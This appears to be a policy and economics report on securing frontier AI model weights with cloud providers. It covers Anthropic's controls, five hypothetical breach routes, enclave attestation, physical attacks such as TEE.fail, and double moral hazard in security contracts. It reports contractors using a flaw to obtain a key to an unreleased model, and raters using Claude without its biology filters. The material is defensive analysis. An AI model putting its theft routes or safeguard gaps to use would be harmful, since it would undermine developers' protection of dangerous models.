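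Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes much the same scope for weight protection, which covers criminals, activist hackers and corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders or states with new attacks on unknown flaws. According to the summary, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently protect against the excluded threats, and that the problem will get harder, partly because of new computing at providers whose security maturity varies.

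The August report also disclosed problems with the staff of other suppliers. From May 2025 until April 2026, roughly 50,000 people working for companies that rate Claude's answers used it without the filters that block dangerous biology. Only those companies had vetted them. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks. Neither incident exposed any weights, and a rating company is a very different supplier from Amazon. But both incidents are evidence against Karnofsky's assumption that people with authorised access are a small and carefully vetted group, at least when another company hires them.

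### The controls Anthropic lists

The ten security controls in the February report show more clearly than the report's definitions whom Anthropic can stop. Several apply to people who log in through Anthropic's own systems. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold them. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. These controls help against a stolen password or a disgruntled researcher, but not against a technician who has physical access to the hardware and doesn't need to log in.

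Other controls could catch a thief who works for the provider, though they depend partly on the provider's equipment. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and it uses the cloud provider's policy tools to block copies to storage outside its perimeter. If the provider's executives had ordered the theft, the provider could presumably interfere with both controls. On Bedrock, AWS would have to run equivalent controls itself.

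Anthropic's May 2025 list of attack routes has a similar gap, with no example involving a technician inside a rented data centre. It counts attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain risk, but its examples of physical attacks are break-ins at offices and the coercion of employees.

### The promise applied to the five breaches

All five breach cases involve a state attacker, and Anthropic's promise covers none of them if the state was specifically targeting Anthropic. In **case C**, where an intelligence service recruits a technician, it doesn't matter whether "insider" includes provider staff, because Anthropic separately excludes states that target it by compromising insiders.

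Anthropic's promise might still cover an attack by a state that wasn't singling out the company. In **case A**, an intelligence service could send the same fraudulent login page to thousands of companies and happen to deceive an Anthropic employee. **Case D** is harder to classify. A state might steal the provider's signing key to read many customers' files, discover that Anthropic is one of those customers, and then try to steal the weights. The attack would have started as a broad campaign and become a targeted one, and Anthropic's wording doesn't settle which description applies.

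The meaning of "insider" matters more when criminals or a rival company use the same methods. If a rival bribes the technician in case C, Anthropic's promise covers the theft under two of the three readings above but not the third. In cases B, D and E, the promise covers an attack by criminals or a rival unless the attacker is one of the ten or so strongest groups. It also covers an attack by criminals who steal the employee's login in case A, because having an insider's password doesn't make them insiders. But one participant in the 2025 discussion doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised crime while excluding its most privileged staff, since criminals commonly break in by taking over such a person's account. The doubt is fair, although requiring a second person's approval helps against both the employee and the thief.

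### What a clear promise would say

It would help if developers defined "insider" in their promises, but it would be better to replace the word with a description of people's employers and access. Repairing a server, logging in to it and having permission to read the weights are different kinds of access, and a developer may be able to defend against people with one kind but not another.

The promise would also need to distinguish between an employee of the provider acting alone and the provider acting as a company. Cameras, access logs and a second person's approval can stop a lone technician, but the provider's executives can order staff to turn them off. A developer could honestly promise protection against a dishonest technician at its provider while admitting that it relies on contracts and the law to deter the provider itself. Anthropic may well believe something close to this, but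 it has not said so in those terms.

Cloud providers that compete with the developer need a separate rule. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic envisions a safety regime for developers whose AI can automate AI research, and says that companies bound by it need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. Under such a regime, Google could hold Claude's weights without Anthropic having to plan for Google stealing them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it treats Google as a threat in the meantime.

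Finally, the developer would have to say which copies the promise covers and how it knows the provider is doing its part. The developer can offer its own logs and tests as evidence for a copy on machines it operates. For a copy that only the provider's staff can reach, it has to rely on reports from the provider and the provider's auditors, and it should say so in any promise about that copy.

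## How far hardware encryption can remove the need to trust the provider

Confidential computing could give a developer better evidence than its provider's reports, because the evidence would come from the hardware that runs the model. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are too immature for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), so the hardware still has to decrypt the weights to use them. But it does so only in a part of the machine that the provider's software cannot read.

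### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic set out a reference design for running a model this way. The protected part of the machine is an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The design works in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file with the provider, which can copy the file but not read it.
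2. The provider starts a small program in an enclave. The hardware keeps the machine's operating system out of the enclave's memory and disables debugging tools.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, including the start-up code, and signs it with a secret key. The signed document is an attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created for this exchange.
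4. The enclave sends the attestation to a key service, which holds the key to the weights. The key service checks the signature and whether the developer has approved that software.
5. If the checks succeed, the key service encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.

An attestation identifies the program in the enclave but can't show that the program is safe. The developer has to read the source code and check that the finished program matches it. If the provider builds the program alone, it could add a hidden function that copies the weights out. The two companies can guard against this by building the program separately from the same code and comparing the results.

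Most of a model's calculations run on separate AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. Some GPUs, starting with NVIDIA's H100, have their own enclaves. A developer can also attach an unprotected AI chip to an enclave on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that approach "not airtight" because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted.

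### Who controls the key

The guarantee fails if the provider runs the key service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer one, and it is the easiest choice because it may already be able to check attestations. But the provider's staff can reach the key service physically and over the network, so they could bypass its rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the rules.

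The developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, which would also limit what the provider could hand over to a government. The developer then has to protect the keys, secure a connection across the internet and check attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the engineering is hard. In a third arrangement, the key service runs inside the enclave and the key never leaves it. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the developer would have to keep one running at all times to avoid losing the key.

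*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Google's Confidential Space product can have Intel verify an attestation before a key service releases any keys. Customers who do this don't have to rely on Google to vouch for its own machines, but if they leave their keys with Google, they still have to trust Google with them.

### Trust moves to the chip maker, which may be the provider

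A developer that uses this design on NVIDIA chips relies less on its cloud provider and more on NVIDIA. NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture, and every attestation from the chip depends on that key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the provider responsible for guaranteeing that such keys haven't leaked, but a provider that buys its chips from NVIDIA can hardly guarantee how NVIDIA handled the keys. Outsiders also struggle to check NVIDIA's design, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study, describes as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

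Amazon designs much of its own hardware, so hardware protections do less to remove a developer's need to trust its cloud provider. Amazon's Nitro system puts storage and networking on separate cards, runs a very small virtualization layer that nobody can log in to, and uses a security chip to block unauthorised firmware changes. According to AWS, even its most privileged staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that Amazon makes the same claim for data sent to GPUs and to Trainium, its own AI chip. Customers get this protection automatically, but they depend on Amazon for the cards, the virtualization layer and Trainium.

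Amazon has offered more evidence for its claims than most providers. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) cites the NCC Group review and a commitment in AWS's service terms. It also describes 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, keeps virtual machines apart. According to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof is limited to starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The component is available on machines with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Saidi makes no claim about machines with AI chips. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

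This is strong evidence against an accidental flaw in the virtualization layer. It is weaker evidence against tampering by Amazon, because outsiders still need Amazon's word, or a signature from Amazon's hardware, to know that a particular machine runs the proven code. Amazon designs that hardware, so its executives could in principle order a change to it. Wilson, an Amazon engineer, told a 2026 conference that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

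### Physical attacks, and the vendors' response

In 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of these protections. KU Leuven in Belgium reported that its team and colleagues in Birmingham had extracted sensitive information from protected servers using Battering RAM, an attack that required limited access to the server's motherboard and a device costing less than 50 euros. In October, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, which worked on newer machines. SecurityWeek reported that it defeated the latest protections from Intel and AMD, and also NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on them.

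Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view and had no plans to provide a mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News also found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The researchers suggested software countermeasures, but these are likely to be expensive. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes the weakness to the processor's memory encryption, so a proper fix requires hardware changes.

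How much this matters depends on who the thief is. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than other sites, and a foreign agent would have to get past the guards. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, which would stop many thieves but perhaps not one who works for the provider. Schneier's objection is the stronger one for model weights, because a developer that wants protection from its provider's staff gains little from an enclave that depends on those staff to keep intruders out. RAND also made protection against physical attack a condition for enclaves at SL4 and SL5, and Intel and AMD say their chips don't provide it against attacks of this kind.

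### Who must prevent each breach

The table shows how the full design applies to the five breach cases when the developer runs its own key service and the provider bought the chips from another company.

| Case | What the hardware changes | Who must prevent the theft |
|---|---|---|
| A: stolen employee login | The thief gets encrypted files, unless the login can change the key rules or the approved software | Developer |
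| B: flaw in the virtualization layer | The thief sees only encrypted memory | Chip maker, with the provider still fixing the flaw |
| C: recruited technician | The technician can't read the weights through ordinary access, but could attack the hardware | Provider |
| D: forged logins | The thief can open the developer's cloud account but not its key service | Developer, for the key service; provider, for its signing key |
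| E: altered firmware | The attestation may reveal the change | Chip maker and its suppliers, with the provider inspecting deliveries |

The developer gains most in case D. By running its own key service, it can make the forged logins nearly useless, as long as that service doesn't accept logins from the same identity system. The developer is then responsible for securing the key service.

The developer can reduce its exposure in case A by shutting out its own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to set up a machine that the customer's employees can't enter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and suggest that, for the most dangerous models, a developer might deny its own staff access to the weights from the start of training. The thief would then have to target the people who write and build the enclave program.

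In case B the chip maker takes on a duty of its own, although on Nitro that duty stays with Amazon. Case E is the least certain, because a state that altered the part that produces attestations, or stole the key used to sign them, could make a compromised machine look genuine. Case C barely changes, because the provider still has to vet and watch its technicians, and the developer still can't see how well it does so.

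### What developers use in 2026

Cloud customers can already rent much of the necessary hardware. Google has made NVIDIA's H100-generation chips generally available in Confidential Space, and in June 2026 it began previewing protected machines with a newer Blackwell GPU. Lugani and Narjala also announced that Apple is extending its private AI service to Google Cloud, using Intel and NVIDIA enclaves. The AI developer Cohere sells a service that runs its models in enclaves, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel as the independent verifier. Vendors of these products mostly promise privacy for users' data, though the same enclave can protect the model's weights.

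The most capable models are further behind. In July, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) described projects to bring confidential computing to production as "underway" at Microsoft and OpenAI and at Amazon and Anthropic. A month earlier, *OpenPcc* (2026) noted that Anthropic's paper had come without an implementation anyone could deploy. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimated a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such a service by mid-2027. Claude already gets Nitro's standard protection wherever it runs on Nitro machines, but that protection doesn't include a key that Amazon can't access.

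The agenda drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security priorities. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which co-wrote the 2025 design and sells security services to AI developers. They disclosed this and acknowledged that the gap between demonstrations and working systems is "substantial".

### The cost in speed and engineering

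NVIDIA advertises that its GPUs run at up to 98% of normal speed with encryption on. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a much larger slowdown for language models served on two Blackwell systems. The GPU's raw calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed on one of them, but overall throughput fell 13–27%, mainly because data moved more slowly between the main processor and the GPU. A developer with losses of that size would need about 15–37% more machines to serve the same traffic, which is a large expense for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing. Yin and Wang think better software can recover some of the lost throughput.

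The engineering may be harder to advance with money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security research. Confidential computing and managing the keys to encrypted model weights were among eight areas that respondents rated highly important but unlikely to advance much with $10 million over two years. The sample was small, and only a few people rated some areas. Gekker and colleagues name more specific obstacles, such as managing keys for many machines and monitoring a system without breaking its confidentiality. Security staff who suspect a break-in also can't investigate inside the enclave, which helps a thief who has already got in.

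### Verifying a training cluster

All of this is harder for training, and current efforts mainly concern serving. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers neither training nor the connections between AI chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers can encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors as one unit. NVIDIA lists it as in full production. A training run on 10,000 such GPUs would still need about 139 racks, and the developer would have to protect the traffic between them and encrypt every saved checkpoint.

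Software could collect and check attestations from all those racks. A bigger obstacle than the number of machines is the lack of an industry standard for attestations from different chips. Anthropic, which uses four families of chips, would need to verify each kind separately. Even a complete set of valid attestations wouldn't prove that nobody had tampered with a server, since TEE.fail undermined attestation itself. A developer can hope to verify the software across a cluster, but it still has to trust the provider about who has had physical access to the machines.

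Gekker and colleagues propose closing that gap with new hardware, a secure weight module that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, with no operating system and only a few permitted operations. They cite estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and expect the full module to be several years from production. They want it to reduce performance by less than 10%. The module would not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers, because that requires no access to the data centre.

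## Why two firms that share a defence may each spend too little

Even with encrypted chips, a developer has to trust its provider about who has touched the machines, and the provider has to trust the developer to guard its own logins. Each firm pays for its own precautions, but both benefit from them, and neither can easily see how much the other has done. Economists call this double moral hazard. Moral hazard means taking too little care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken, and it is double when the outcome depends on the hidden efforts of two parties.

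Most research on double moral hazard is mathematical and works out what self-interested firms would do under a given contract. Its closest case to AI hosting is companies that hire outsiders to run their firewalls and watch for intruders. There is good evidence that people work harder when they keep more of the result. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, cites a study of a car-glass company that switched from fixed pay to pay per piece. Output per worker rose 44%, and about half of the increase came from the average worker doing more. The models below assume that security spending responds to money in a similar way.

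### Shares of one loss add up to one

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proved that when members of a group choose their effort in private and then divide what they produce, no way of dividing it gets every member to work as hard as would be best for the group.

The same reasoning applies when the firms share a loss. Suppose a theft would cost the developer and the provider L dollars in total, and their contract leaves the developer with a share s of that loss and the provider with the rest. If one more dollar of the developer's security spending lowers the probability of theft by q, it saves the two firms q × L on average. Together, the firms gain from more spending by the developer until q × L falls to one dollar. But the developer itself saves only s × q × L, so it stops too early unless it bears the whole loss. The same is true of the provider. They can't both bear the whole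 loss, so at least one of them spends too little.

In *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, Border calls the short version of this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which payments change smoothly with output. The full proof also covers rules under which payments jump. If nobody can tell who slacked, each member must face a penalty for a bad result that is large enough to deter that member from slacking. With two members, the penalties must therefore add up to about twice the lost value, but a rule that only divides the output can take away no more than the lost value.

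The solution is to have an outsider collect a penalty. If a theft costs the developer $10 billion, the provider could pay another $10 billion to a third party. Each firm would then face the whole loss, and together they would lose $20 billion, half of it to the third party. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the outsider a "budget breaker" and notes that Holmstrom's result helps to explain why companies have outside owners. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987) points out that the remedy is less reliable when the firms dislike risk. That probably describes an AI developer that a single theft could bankrupt, but not Amazon or Microsoft.

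### A worked example in billions of dollars

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A theft of model weights costs the developer and the provider 10 between them, in billions of dollars. It costs everyone else 20, which is the external loss. The developer's effort is a and the provider's is b, and each measures how far that firm's precautions lower the probability of theft:

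probability of theft = 0.8 − a − b

The efforts cost 50a² and 50b², so each further reduction is more expensive than the last.

If the developer bears the whole private loss of 10, it chooses a to minimise 10 × (0.8 − a − b) + 50a². Extra effort saves it 10 per unit and costs 100a per unit, so it chooses a = 0.1. The provider loses nothing from a theft, so it makes no effort (b = 0), and the probability of theft is 0.70.

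If the firms split the loss evenly, extra effort saves each of them only 5 per unit, and each stops at 0.05. The probability is again 0.70, because the two efforts add up to the same total. Reaching that total costs less, though, because each firm's first units of effort are the cheapest. Any other split also gives 0.70.

If the two firms could see each other's efforts and agree on what was best for them jointly, each would choose an effort of 0.1 and the probability would fall to 0.60. If they also counted the 20 that falls on other people, each would choose 0.3 and the probability would fall to 0.20.

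| Who bears what | Developer's effort | Provider's effort | Probability of theft | Cost of effort | Expected loss to everyone | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears the private loss | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 21.00 | 21.50 |
| Even split of the private loss | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 21.00 | 21.25 |
| Firms' joint optimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 18.00 | 19.00 |
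| Social optimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 15.00 |

Dividing the defence between two firms therefore costs society 2.25 or 2.5, depending on who bears the private loss. The firms' disregard for harm to outsiders costs another 4. A better contract between the firms could recover only the loss from dividing the defence. To recover the other 4, someone would have to hold the firms responsible for harm to outsiders.

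The firms also have little reason to write the better contract. Moving from the even split to their joint optimum lowers their combined costs from $7.25 billion to $7.00 billion, a saving of $250 million, while outsiders save $2 billion. If the contract costs more than $250 million to negotiate and police, the firms are better off without it.

These proportions depend heavily on the invented losses. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and keeps quiet about it, the developer may lose few customers. Suppose the private loss is 2 and the external loss is 28. When the developer bears the private loss, the split then costs society about 0.6, and the firms' disregard for outsiders costs it about 7.8. How the two firms share the damage matters less when the theft hurts them less.

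### When the weaker defence decides

In that example, one firm's effort can replace the other's. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats this "total effort" case as one of three. Security depends on the party that does least in the "weakest link" case, and on the one that does most in the "best shot" case.

The weakest-link version of the example is:

probability of theft = 0.8 − 2 × min(a, b)

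where min(a, b) is the smaller of the two efforts. The factor of 2 keeps the firms' joint optimum at 0.60 and the social optimum at 0.20. But if the developer bears the whole private loss, the provider again does nothing, and now the developer's spending achieves nothing either. It gives up as well, and the probability stays at 0.80.

An even split does far better. Each firm saves 5 × 2 = 10 per unit of extra effort as long as the other firm matches it, so both are willing to raise their effort to 0.1. That gives 0.60, the firms' joint optimum, without any outsider. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom, whose proof requires that more effort by any one member always improves the result, because here more effort by one firm alone changes nothing.

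However, the firms may not reach 0.60. If each expects the other to stop at 0.03, neither gains by doing more, and the same is true at any equal level of effort from 0 to 0.1. Both firms would prefer the top of that range, where each has an expected cost of 3.5 instead of 4. An agreed security standard would help them reach it, and neither would have much reason to break the agreement while it believed the other was keeping it.

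Uneven splits of the loss work badly in this version. A provider that bears only 1 of the 10 won't raise its effort above 0.02, which leaves the probability of theft at 0.76 however careful the developer is. If the provider also expects to lose 1 in business from other customers who hear about the theft, and the total is still 10, it will raise its effort to 0.04 and the probability can fall to 0.72. A provider's concern for its reputation therefore matters more here than in the total-effort version, where moving a little of the loss from one firm to the other doesn't change the probability.

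In the best-shot case, suppose the probability is 0.8 minus the larger of the two firms' efforts. One firm should then do all the work and bear all the loss.

| How the defences combine | Developer bears the private loss | Even split | Firms' joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Weakest link | 0.80 | 0.60 at best, 0.80 at worst | 0.60 |
| Best shot | 0.70 | 0.75, with only one firm acting | 0.70 |

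Whether sharing a loss weakens security depends on how the two parties' defences combine. An even split works well in the weakest-link case, but that result is fragile. In *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019) used a smoother version, in which an attacker can get in through either party's defences but a strong defence on one side still helps a little. The best way to divide the loss was still in half, but each party then made only half the ideal effort, and the two lost half of what an ideal joint defence would have gained them.

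Model weights have features of more than one case. An attacker can choose between routes, which resembles the weakest link. If the developer makes it very hard to steal an employee's login (case A), a state can instead recruit a technician at the data centre (case C). *Managing Security Outsourcing in the Presence of Strategic Hackers* finds that a hacker who weighs costs and benefits will give up on less valuable targets, but a frontier model's weights are among the last targets such an attacker would abandon.

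Along a single route, the two firms' defences often back each other up, as encrypted memory does in case B and the developer's own key service does in case D. These second barriers make theft harder, but they also give each firm an excuse to rely on the other. Hui and colleagues modelled defences that an attacker must defeat one after the other, and found that both parties did too little under an ordinary refund contract. Case E, which involves altered firmware, adds a chip supplier, and if the three companies split the loss evenly, each bears only a third of it.

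### Refunds, penalties and payments between clients

Much of the theory on security contracts concerns managed security service providers, companies that run defences for many clients at once. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013) modelled one such provider with two clients in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*. Under the usual contract, the provider promises a client a refund after a breach. They proved that no refund amount leads both sides to make the ideal effort. The provider works hard enough only if it must refund the client's entire loss, but a client that will get everything back has no reason to be careful.

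They then added a further cost after each breach, which might seem to be Holmstrom's remedy. It fails in both of the forms they considered:

- If the money goes to a third party, the provider won't offer the terms that are best for all three. It proposes whatever is best for itself and its clients, and money that leaves the group is a loss to them.
- If the contract simply destroys the money, each breach becomes more expensive, so the ideal efforts rise. The provider still reaches its ideal only by refunding everything, and then the clients do nothing.

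In the worked example, paying an outsider 10 after every theft would cost the two firms 6 on average and save them at most 0.5, so the outsider would have to pay them something in advance for them to agree. Hui and colleagues describe such an arrangement, called reverse insurance. A third party, usually a government, pays the client its expected loss at the start and collects from the provider after a breach. With the numbers above, the third party would pay 6 and have a 60% chance of collecting 10, so it would break even. But a theft would cost the two firms 20 together if they reported it and only 10 if they concealed it.

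Lee and colleagues also found that spillovers between clients can make underspending worse. If one client's precautions protect the provider's other clients, that client ignores the benefit to them when it decides how much to spend. Breaches can also spread from one client to another. Hui and colleagues cite a March 2013 incident in South Korea, in which an attacker used compromised accounts to send malware through the update system of the security company AhnLab to its other clients.

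Lee and colleagues propose a contract that links several clients. With two clients, X and Y, and no spillovers between them, the provider pays Y an amount equal to X's loss if X suffers a breach, and pays X an amount equal to Y's loss if Y suffers one. Each client thus serves as the outsider for the other. The provider pays the full cost of every breach, and each client still bears its own loss in full because the payments it receives don't depend on its own security. With more clients, the provider divides the payment for each breach equally among all the others, and the payments for separate breaches add up. If clients' precautions do protect one another, the client that suffered the breach may also have to pay.

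### Refunds that depend on the client's own care

Hui and colleagues looked at the standard contracts of eight security providers, including IBM, Verizon and BT, and found none that paid other clients. Many made compensation conditional on the client's own actions. IBM, for example, would refund part of the monthly fee for some services only if the client had supplied accurate details of its network. Hui and colleagues wanted to know whether such a contract between two parties could work.

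They proved that a contract can get full effort from both firms, provided someone can check the client's effort after a breach. The provider refunds the whole loss if the client met a minimum effort set in the contract, and otherwise nothing. In the total-effort example, the client is the developer and its minimum would be a = 0.1. The provider then bears the full loss of 10 and chooses b = 0.1. The developer also makes its full effort, because it would lose the entire refund by doing slightly less. The probability of a breach is 0.60. The contract needs no third party because it uses information that the team in Holmstrom's model didn't have. The provider would, however, have to raise its price by at least 6.5 to cover the expected refund and its own precautions.

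A contract could instead reduce the refund in proportion to the client's negligence. In the example, a developer that did nothing would get back about 8.6 of its 10. It would suffer more thefts but get less for each, so its expected refund would stay at 6 and it would gain nothing by making less effort. This requires a complete audit of what the client did, and Hui and colleagues found that small errors in the audit usually spoil it. The simple minimum tolerates errors better. If auditors tend to understate a client's effort by a known margin, the contract can lower the minimum by that margin, and both parties will still make the ideal effort unless the margin is too large.

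A liability cap prevents all of these contracts from working fully. If the provider in the example never owes more than 1, its effort falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the probability rises to 0.69, even if the developer does everything the contract requires. Hui and colleagues found that a cap weakens the contracts with conditional refunds less than those involving other clients or a government, because the refund still gives the client a reason to be careful. Caps are very common, and a provider's inability to pay can act as a cap even if the contract doesn't include one.

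The firms could also divide the loss by route. Hui and colleagues noticed that even an ordinary refund works if the system divides into parts with separate values and the provider pays for the part it protects. Model weights can't be divided this way, because every copy is the whole model, but thefts can be divided by the route the thief took. Suppose the 0.8 in the example consists of two routes, with a probability of 0.4 − a through the developer's systems and 0.4 − b through the provider's. If each firm bears the full loss of 10 for thefts through its own systems, each chooses 0.1 and the total probability of theft falls to 0.60. The contract could be based on the published responsibility tables, which already assign most layers to one firm or the other. The firms would still have to agree on how the thief got in, which would be difficult in case D and perhaps impossible in case E.

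In all these papers, "first best" or "socially optimal" means best for the provider and its clients. In the worked example, that is 0.60 rather than 0.20. Even a perfect contract of this kind would leave out the harm stolen weights could do to everyone else.

### A few large clients that compete with each other

The contract that links clients fits AI hosting poorly. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave each host both Anthropic and OpenAI. If someone stole Anthropic's weights from Microsoft, the contract could require Microsoft to pay OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI would profit from the theft of a rival's model, so it would have a strong reason not to warn Anthropic of an attack it had noticed. If Microsoft had 1,001 similar clients, the other 1,000 would each receive only $10 million, but no cloud provider hosts anywhere near that many frontier developers.

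Large clients, however, can negotiate. A small business accepts a cloud provider's standard terms, while a developer that promises to spend $100 billion can ask for inspections, a minimum standard for vetting technicians, or a larger refund. The models mostly assume that the provider makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but this assumption makes little difference. Lee and colleagues show in an appendix that bargaining power changes the upfront fee but not the payments after a breach.

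The size of the loss is a bigger difficulty. Amazon could survive a $10 billion payment, but some of the newer cloud providers probably couldn't. A contract can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it gives these providers no extra reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

### Repeated dealing

In the models, the contract is also a one-off deal, but Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs to 2036. Firms that expect to deal with each other for years can reward good behaviour and punish bad without putting the terms in writing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a related idea of Holmstrom's, that people may work hard for a fixed wage because good results now raise what the market will pay them later. A cloud provider has thousands of other customers who would hear about a serious breach, which is probably the best reason to expect it to take more care than its contract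 requires.

But reputation works only if a developer can judge its provider's effort from results, and it can learn very little from whether a theft occurs. If both firms in the total-effort example choose 0.1, the probability of theft is 0.60. If the provider secretly halves its effort, the probability rises to 0.65. Whether or not it suffers a theft, the developer can hardly tell if the provider cut its effort. Long contracts also weaken the threat to leave, because a developer that has promised a minimum payment for ten years can't easily punish a careless provider.

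Each firm also knows about weaknesses of its own that the other may not. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that the simple remedies apply when hidden effort is the only problem. In its example, professional cycling, the riders also know privately how fit they are on the day. Similarly, a provider may know that one of its buildings has poor access controls and prefer not to tell a customer that could move elsewhere.

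### What an audit would have to measure

Holmstrom's problem may disappear if one partner can see what another does. Miller (1997) proved that when one partner observes and reports on the effort of at least one other, the partners can divide their output so that all of them put in ideal effort, without an outsider. But this result covers partnerships where effort alone determines the outcome, and luck plays a large part in whether a thief succeeds.

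In a cloud, the provider runs the system that records logins and permission changes, so after a breach it could often check whether the developer had met an agreed minimum. The developer sees much less of what happens in the provider's buildings. This difference suits the conditional refund quite well, since that contract requires a check only on the client, here the developer. But a provider that could owe billions would have a strong incentive to find the developer negligent, so an independent auditor would need access to the provider's logs.

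Measuring more things can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* gives an exact condition for when a team can get ideal effort without an outsider and without fining members more than they can pay. For two firms, the number of separately measured results must exceed their combined number of tasks. With one task each, they need at least three results, and "theft or no theft" is only one. With five tasks each, they need at least eleven. Patching times, the results of practice break-ins and the share of technicians who have passed a given check could all count, if they respond to effort in sufficiently different ways.

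Rewarding whatever is easy to measure can draw effort away from other work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites an experiment in Chinese factories in which output rose and quality fell after workers began to receive a bonus for each piece. A provider that earned a bonus for clean SOC 2 reports might move staff from looking for a recruited technician to preparing paperwork, because SOC 2 auditors test routine controls. When one important task is very hard to measure, it can be better to avoid strong rewards for any task and impose a requirement instead. In *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, Hui, Hui and Yue (2012) found that a mandatory security requirement raised the provider's effort in their model.

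### Thefts that nobody detects

Every contract so far pays out only if someone notices the breach. Thieves copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. If the firms in the example discover only half of all thefts, a promise to pay 10 is worth the same to the provider as a promise to pay 5, and its effort under the conditional refund falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The obvious correction is to double the payment to 20.

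That correction can backfire if the provider also looks for thefts. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) studied clients that hire one company both to prevent and to detect breaches, which was the usual practice. It found that such a company has a significant disincentive to put effort into detection. A larger payment would presumably strengthen that disincentive, since each theft the company discovered would cost it more.

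Some security experts advised clients to hire one company to run their defences and another to detect intruders. Cezar and colleagues found that this gives the detecting company more reason to look, but creates new conflicts of interest between the client and the two companies. It also loses the benefits of doing both jobs together, because people who run a defence learn things that help them spot intruders. The result can be worse than hiring one company for both. Cezar and colleagues propose a different contract that does better than either arrangement on several measures.

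When a developer runs its own service on rented machines, the two jobs are already partly separate. The developer can watch its own software and the data leaving it, while the provider watches the building and the layers beneath that software. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS does both, which is close to the arrangement Cezar and colleagues warned about. AWS may well monitor its machines carefully to protect its reputation, but a contract that made it pay for every theft it reported would give it less reason to do so.

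Criminals who steal a model may reveal the theft by demanding a ransom or publishing the files. A state that wants to use the model has good reason to keep the theft secret. Payments after a breach therefore give both firms more reason to guard against criminals than against the state attackers in the five cases.

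## Whether renting from a large cloud is safer than running one's own data centres

Security depends on skill as well as incentives. A provider making half its best effort may still guard a building better than a developer trying its hardest, because the provider has done it for years. In the total-effort example, a company that owned both the model and the data centre would reach the joint optimum, a 0.60 probability of theft, while two equally skilled companies that split the loss evenly would leave the probability at 0.70. For the two companies to match the single owner, the provider must be able to buy the same protection for a third of what the developer would pay. If the developer bears the whole loss, the provider's skill makes no difference, because the provider has no reason to use it.

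### What a hyperscaler does better

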